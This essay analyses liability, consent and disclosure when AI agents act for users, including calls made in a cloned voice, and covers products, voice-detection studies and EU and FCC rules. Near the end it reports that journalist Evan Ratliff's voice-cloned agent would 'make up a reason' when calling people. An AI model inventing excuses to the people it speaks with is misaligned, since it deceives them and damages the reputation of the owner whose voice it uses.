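If an AI agent buys a plane ticket that goes beyond what the traveller permitted, the fairest split is for the airline to bear the loss when it could read the limit on the agent's permission, and for the agent's provider to bear it when that limit was private. Providers should have to carry insurance so that a claim against a small company isn't worthless. The traveller would still pay if his instructions were vague or he had accepted the ticket.

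An airline that refunds a ticket under this rule might complain that the provider's software made the first mistake and ask the provider to contribute. Sharing some of the cost is reasonable, since a provider that never paid for these refunds could get careless about limits and leave airlines to catch the errors. But if the airline could recover the full €900, it would have little reason to check the limit before selling the ticket.

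## An agent that speaks in its owner's voice

Maria asks an AI agent to phone the garage in a clone of her voice, book a replacement of her car's front brake pads for up to €250 and tell whoever answers that it is an AI. The agent needs both her consent to use her voice and her authority to order the repair, and she can give one without the other. If she consents only to the use of her voice, the agent may read out a message she has written but may not accept a price. Authority to order the repair would let it agree to €240 in some other voice, but wouldn't allow it to copy hers from her voicemail greeting.

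### Products that already combine the two

The closest product to Maria's call is Clone, from REALLY, a small American phone company that uses T-Mobile's network. Android Authority's *This T-Mobile MVNO is building a voice clone to take your calls* (2026) reported in May that Clone, then in beta, answers in the subscriber's voice, finds out what the caller wants and sends a summary afterwards. A promotional article on VentureBeat says it can also place calls from the subscriber's real number. REALLY intends it for routine errands, such as rescheduling a doctor's appointment. According to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile MVNO REALLY bets on AI clone to take the boring calls*, the company's chief executive, Adam Lyons, eventually wants Clone to learn how a subscriber talks differently to a boss, family and friends.

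More companies offer agents that answer calls. The Russian carrier MTS now lets its automatic assistant take missed calls in the number owner's voice, and the reviewer in AndroidInsider.ru's *Автоответчик МТС теперь говорит моим голосом. Показываю, как я его настроил* (2026) thought it sounded almost like him. Android Authority reported that Truecaller, a call-screening app, built a similar feature for paying users with Microsoft's personal voice technology. SkipCalls' *AI Voice Cloning* advertises a receptionist for small businesses that needs a 30-second voice sample, and promises that "callers rarely notice the difference".

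Developers can also build their own agents, using a custom voice from OpenAI or a library voice in ElevenAgents, the agent service from ElevenLabs.

Zoom users who don't want to be on camera can appear in a live meeting as a photo-realistic avatar labelled "AI avatar", according to TechFinitive's *The story behind Zoom's realistic AI avatar*. They are still in the meeting themselves, so the avatar makes no decisions for them. In October Zoom announced an AI agent that helps to run live meetings and a translator that keeps the speaker's voice, as reported by さとまさ (2026) in *Zoom、会話から業務完了までつなぐ新基盤「Unified Context Layer」を発表*. An avatar that negotiated in its owner's absence would combine an agent with a likeness and need permission for each.

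Pavis and Lees describe avatars as overlays on other AI tools. The description fits Maria's agent, because her voice doesn't change what the underlying software is allowed to do. But it can change what listeners assume. One of their examples is the lender Klarna, which put its chief executive's cloned voice on a chatbot for customers. A customer who hears that voice promise a refund might well think the chief executive approved it, even if the chatbot has no power to grant one.

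### One record with two parts

Maria's permission could look like this:

| | Her voice | The repair |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | V18 | T52 |
| What she allows | Speech in her cloned voice on one call to this garage | Booking new front brake pads at this garage |
| Limits | Only what the booking requires, and no reuse of the audio | At most €250, including parts, labour and tax |
| Condition | The agent says at the start that it is an AI | The same |
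| Ends | Monday 7 December, 6 pm | Friday 11 December, 6 pm |
| Where she withdraws it | Her account with the voice platform | Her account with the agent company |
| After withdrawal | No new speech in her voice | No new promises, but one closing message to the garage |

The disclosure condition appears in both columns so that withdrawing her voice doesn't also cancel the agent's duty to say what it is, since the garage would still be talking to a machine.

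The repair limit covers what the agent agrees to as well as what it pays. Google's Call for Me, which phones businesses for Pixel 11 owners, can't complete financial transactions or share health information, so the user has to step in for those (Chen, 2026, *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*). That is a sensible default, but Maria's agent could leave her owing €240 just by agreeing to a repair.

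She should see the whole record before the agent dials. CALL-E, a service that makes calls for other companies' agents, works this way. The user must approve the exact plan for each call and gets proof afterwards of what was agreed, according to the company's press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). But she can't know what the garage will say when she approves the plan.

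The garage can't inspect the record either. An airline's computer can check a signed token, but a mechanic on the phone has only the agent's word. The agent could text a link to a signed summary of the booking, which a large repair chain might check but a busy mechanic probably wouldn't.

### The garage asks for €320

The quote is €70 over the limit. The agent can keep talking in Maria's voice because the call is still about the repair, but it can't accept the quote. It could ask whether cheaper pads are available, or put the mechanic on hold and send Maria the quote. If she agrees to €320 straight away, she has to replace the repair permission but not the voice permission. If she doesn't agree until Tuesday, the voice permission will have expired, so the agent will have to call back in a standard voice.

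Small noises can cause misunderstandings on the phone. Teng Ren, whose company makes CALL-E, describes an agent that mistakes a restaurant host's "mm-hmm" for a question, then treats her unfinished "Tuesday at… let me check" as an offer. If Maria's agent says "mm-hmm, okay" to show that it is listening, the mechanic may take that as accepting his price, which could cost her €70. The agent should repeat the figure and say that nothing is agreed yet.

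Suppose the agent wrongly says yes without having mentioned that it is an AI. The garage could then argue that it heard Maria herself agree. She helped create that impression by lending the agent her voice, which would strengthen a claim of apparent authority. Permission to use her voice doesn't authorise the agent to promise anything, but it can make an unauthorised promise harder for her to disown. If a stranger had cloned her voice from a podcast, she would not be in the same position, because she would have done nothing to mislead the garage.

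The agent can reduce this risk by saying early on that it has a price limit and must ask Maria about anything above it. It doesn't have to give the figure.

### Maria withdraws her voice

Suppose Maria listens in, dislikes how the clone sounds and withdraws permission to use her voice, but still wants the brakes done. The agent then has to continue in a different voice.

Whether the agent can change voices during a call depends on the software. ElevenLabs' payment terms cover conversations that use several library voices, and divide the reward between the voices' owners partly by how long each voice was used. An agent with several voices could switch and say, "I'm still Maria's AI assistant, but I've changed to a different voice." OpenAI fixes the voice when a session starts, so a developer has to open a new session to change it, which might mean putting the mechanic on hold.

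The agent company also has to make sure that withdrawing consent to a voice stops its use in a call already in progress. OpenAI doesn't guarantee in its guide that revoking a voice will stop it in a session already using it, so the agent company should end the session itself. If the voice causes an error when the next session starts, the company should switch to a standard voice. If the whole task were abandoned, Maria would lose a repair she never cancelled.

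All this assumes her clone is private. If she shared it in ElevenLabs' Voice Library, a notice period could keep it in use for months after she withdrew it. A voice that speaks for its owner shouldn't be in the library under those terms.

### Maria cancels the repair during the call

The mechanic offers €240 on Thursday at nine. Just then a neighbour offers to fit the pads for free, and Maria cancels the task. Her agent's authority ends when it receives the cancellation. If it hasn't answered the mechanic, it must not accept. If it accepted two seconds earlier, the garage has a booking, and Maria has to cancel it as any other customer would. The log needs to show when the agent accepted and when it received the cancellation, to the second.

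The order of events is less clear in live speech than in an online purchase. The software may have generated the word "yes" before the owner cancelled but not yet played it. The system therefore has to stop the language model and also discard any speech waiting to be played.

If the agent hung up immediately, the mechanic might assume that the line had dropped, keep Thursday free and order the parts. The record therefore allows the agent one closing message, such as "Maria has cancelled, so please don't book anything." It can say this in Maria's voice, since its permission to use her voice covers the call until six o'clock. If she thinks someone has hijacked the agent, it shouldn't be allowed even the closing message, and she should ring the garage herself.

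### What a familiar voice tells the listener

The mechanic has spoken to Maria a few times and her name comes up on his phone, so he might reasonably conclude that she is on the line. If he realises that he is talking to an AI, he might still think, because it sounds like her, that she is listening or has approved every sentence, but the voice doesn't prove either.

He is unlikely to notice the difference unaided. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged 58% of clones to be human, compared with 62% of real recordings.

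The listeners in these experiments knew that some of the voices might be artificial. A busy mechanic answering the phone has no such warning, and a phone line hides some of the detail that might give a clone away. But the experiments didn't test familiar voices, and Maria's mother might notice a clone because she knows how Maria pauses and which words she stretches.

Researchers at the University of York have been studying familiar voices with an AI version of Michael Caine's. CaraComp's *The Fake Call Sounds Exactly Like Mom. Listen for the Pauses Instead* (2026), which describes the work, says that clones tend to get rhythm, pauses and consonant length wrong more than the sound of the voice. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, so it isn't a neutral source. Even if the claim is right, these clues may disappear as the models improve, and an agent that has learned its owner's speaking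 style already removes some of them.

The usual defence against a fake relative is to hang up and ring back on a saved number, as CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Can Create a Fake Loved One From 3 Seconds* (2026) advises. This still works against a scammer who doesn't control the number. But if Maria used a service like Clone, her mother could ring back and get the clone again. She would know she had reached Maria's line, but not whether she was speaking to Maria. REALLY lets subscribers choose callers who always get through, according to TmoNews' *T-Mobile-Powered MVNO Wants to Let AI Handle Your Calls*. Close family should be on that list from the start.

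### When the caller has to say it is an AI

The EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and this applies to phone calls too, from the start of the conversation. The Act makes an exception when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Maria's agent could hardly rely on that exception, because a good clone of a known customer's voice would be very hard to recognise as an AI.

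The duty falls on the agent's provider, not on Maria, and the Act's labelling rule for deepfakes doesn't cover purely personal use. That exemption wouldn't apply to a garage that answered its phone in its owner's cloned voice, because the use would be professional.

One disclosure may not be enough. If a receptionist hears it and then hands the phone to the mechanic, the mechanic hears only Maria's voice. The agent should repeat the disclosure whenever somebody new comes on the line. It should also say whose voice it is using, because a listener who hears only "I'm an AI assistant" won't know why it sounds like someone he knows.

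American telephone rules address a different concern, unwanted automated calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A caller generally needs the called person's prior consent before using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone, and a similar rule with more exceptions covers home landlines. So if Maria lived in Ohio and the mechanic used his mobile for work, the call might need a third permission, from him. He might have given it by advertising the number for bookings, though that is open to argument. The consent rule generally does not cover business landlines.

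FCC rules also require a message in an artificial voice to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. "Hello, this is Maria Costa" might satisfy that rule while leading the mechanic to believe that Maria herself is speaking. In 2024 the FCC proposed that AI-generated calls also disclose that they are AI-generated, a requirement that would apply only if the commission adopted it. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, supported the idea, particularly for calls that are interactive or use a cloned voice to misrepresent the caller.

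If the agent records the call as proof of the price, it may also have to say so. ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, notes that callers in Australia must generally disclose recording before the conversation starts, but that it is unclear how consistently AI callers do this. A full opening for Maria's agent would therefore be something like "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Costa in a copy of her voice, and I'm recording this call," which takes under ten seconds to say.

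### Whether the agent should sound like her at all

Companies selling these agents argue that a familiar voice is warmer and more personal, and that people are less likely to hang up on it. This is a weak argument for an errand like Maria's once the agent discloses that it isn't her. If the mechanic is more helpful only because he thinks he is talking to Maria, the benefit ends with that disclosure, and if he doesn't care who is calling, any clear voice would do.

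Google's Call for Me introduces itself as an AI assistant and says whom it is calling for. The user can follow a live transcript and take over the call. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, gives the example of adding a second pizza to an order, which an agent can do without imitating the customer.

Using her own voice also carries risks. The garage may keep a recording that somebody could use to clone her voice again. When the agent makes a mistake, it will sound as if Maria is lying. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Radiolab (2024) that when he had an agent phone people in his cloned voice, it could work out whom it was calling and "would make up a reason". An assistant that invents an excuse in its own voice is a faulty product, but the same excuse in Maria's voice could damage her reputation with someone she has to see again. As people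 get more harmless calls from cloned voices, a criminal's call will also seem less odd.

The case for using the owner's voice is stronger among people who know each other, although the risk of confusion is also greater. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google may soon let Gemini pass messages to friends and family. Some people will find it cold to hear their daughter's message in a stranger's voice, and others will find a clone of her voice creepy. Recipients should have some say in which voice they hear, and a simple setting for each contact would be enough.

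It is much stronger for people who have lost their speech. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in a clone of her earlier voice. The words were hers and the software only spoke them, so she had delegated nothing to it. If she had been required to begin with "I'm an AI assistant", the statement would have been false, and on the phone the listener might have hung up. The FCC's 2024 proposal included protection for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to make calls.

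The distinction is harder to draw when the software helps with the words. Someone who types ten words a minute with an eye tracker needs 90 seconds for a 15-word reply, and few people will wait that long on a silent phone line. An agent could offer her three answers. If she chooses each reply, she is still speaking for herself, and "I use a computer to speak" would be an honest introduction. If the agent answers the garage by itself while she rests, it needs the same disclosure and the same €250 limit as Maria's agent.

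For these speakers, a standard voice is a poor substitute, and losing access to the clone does far more harm than it would to Maria. A platform that hosts the voice can stop misuse, but it can also cut off the owner's access over a missed payment or a mistaken ban. Apple's Personal Voice creates the clone on the user's own device. This removes most of that danger, but it also removes most of a platform's power to intervene if someone else gets hold of the device.
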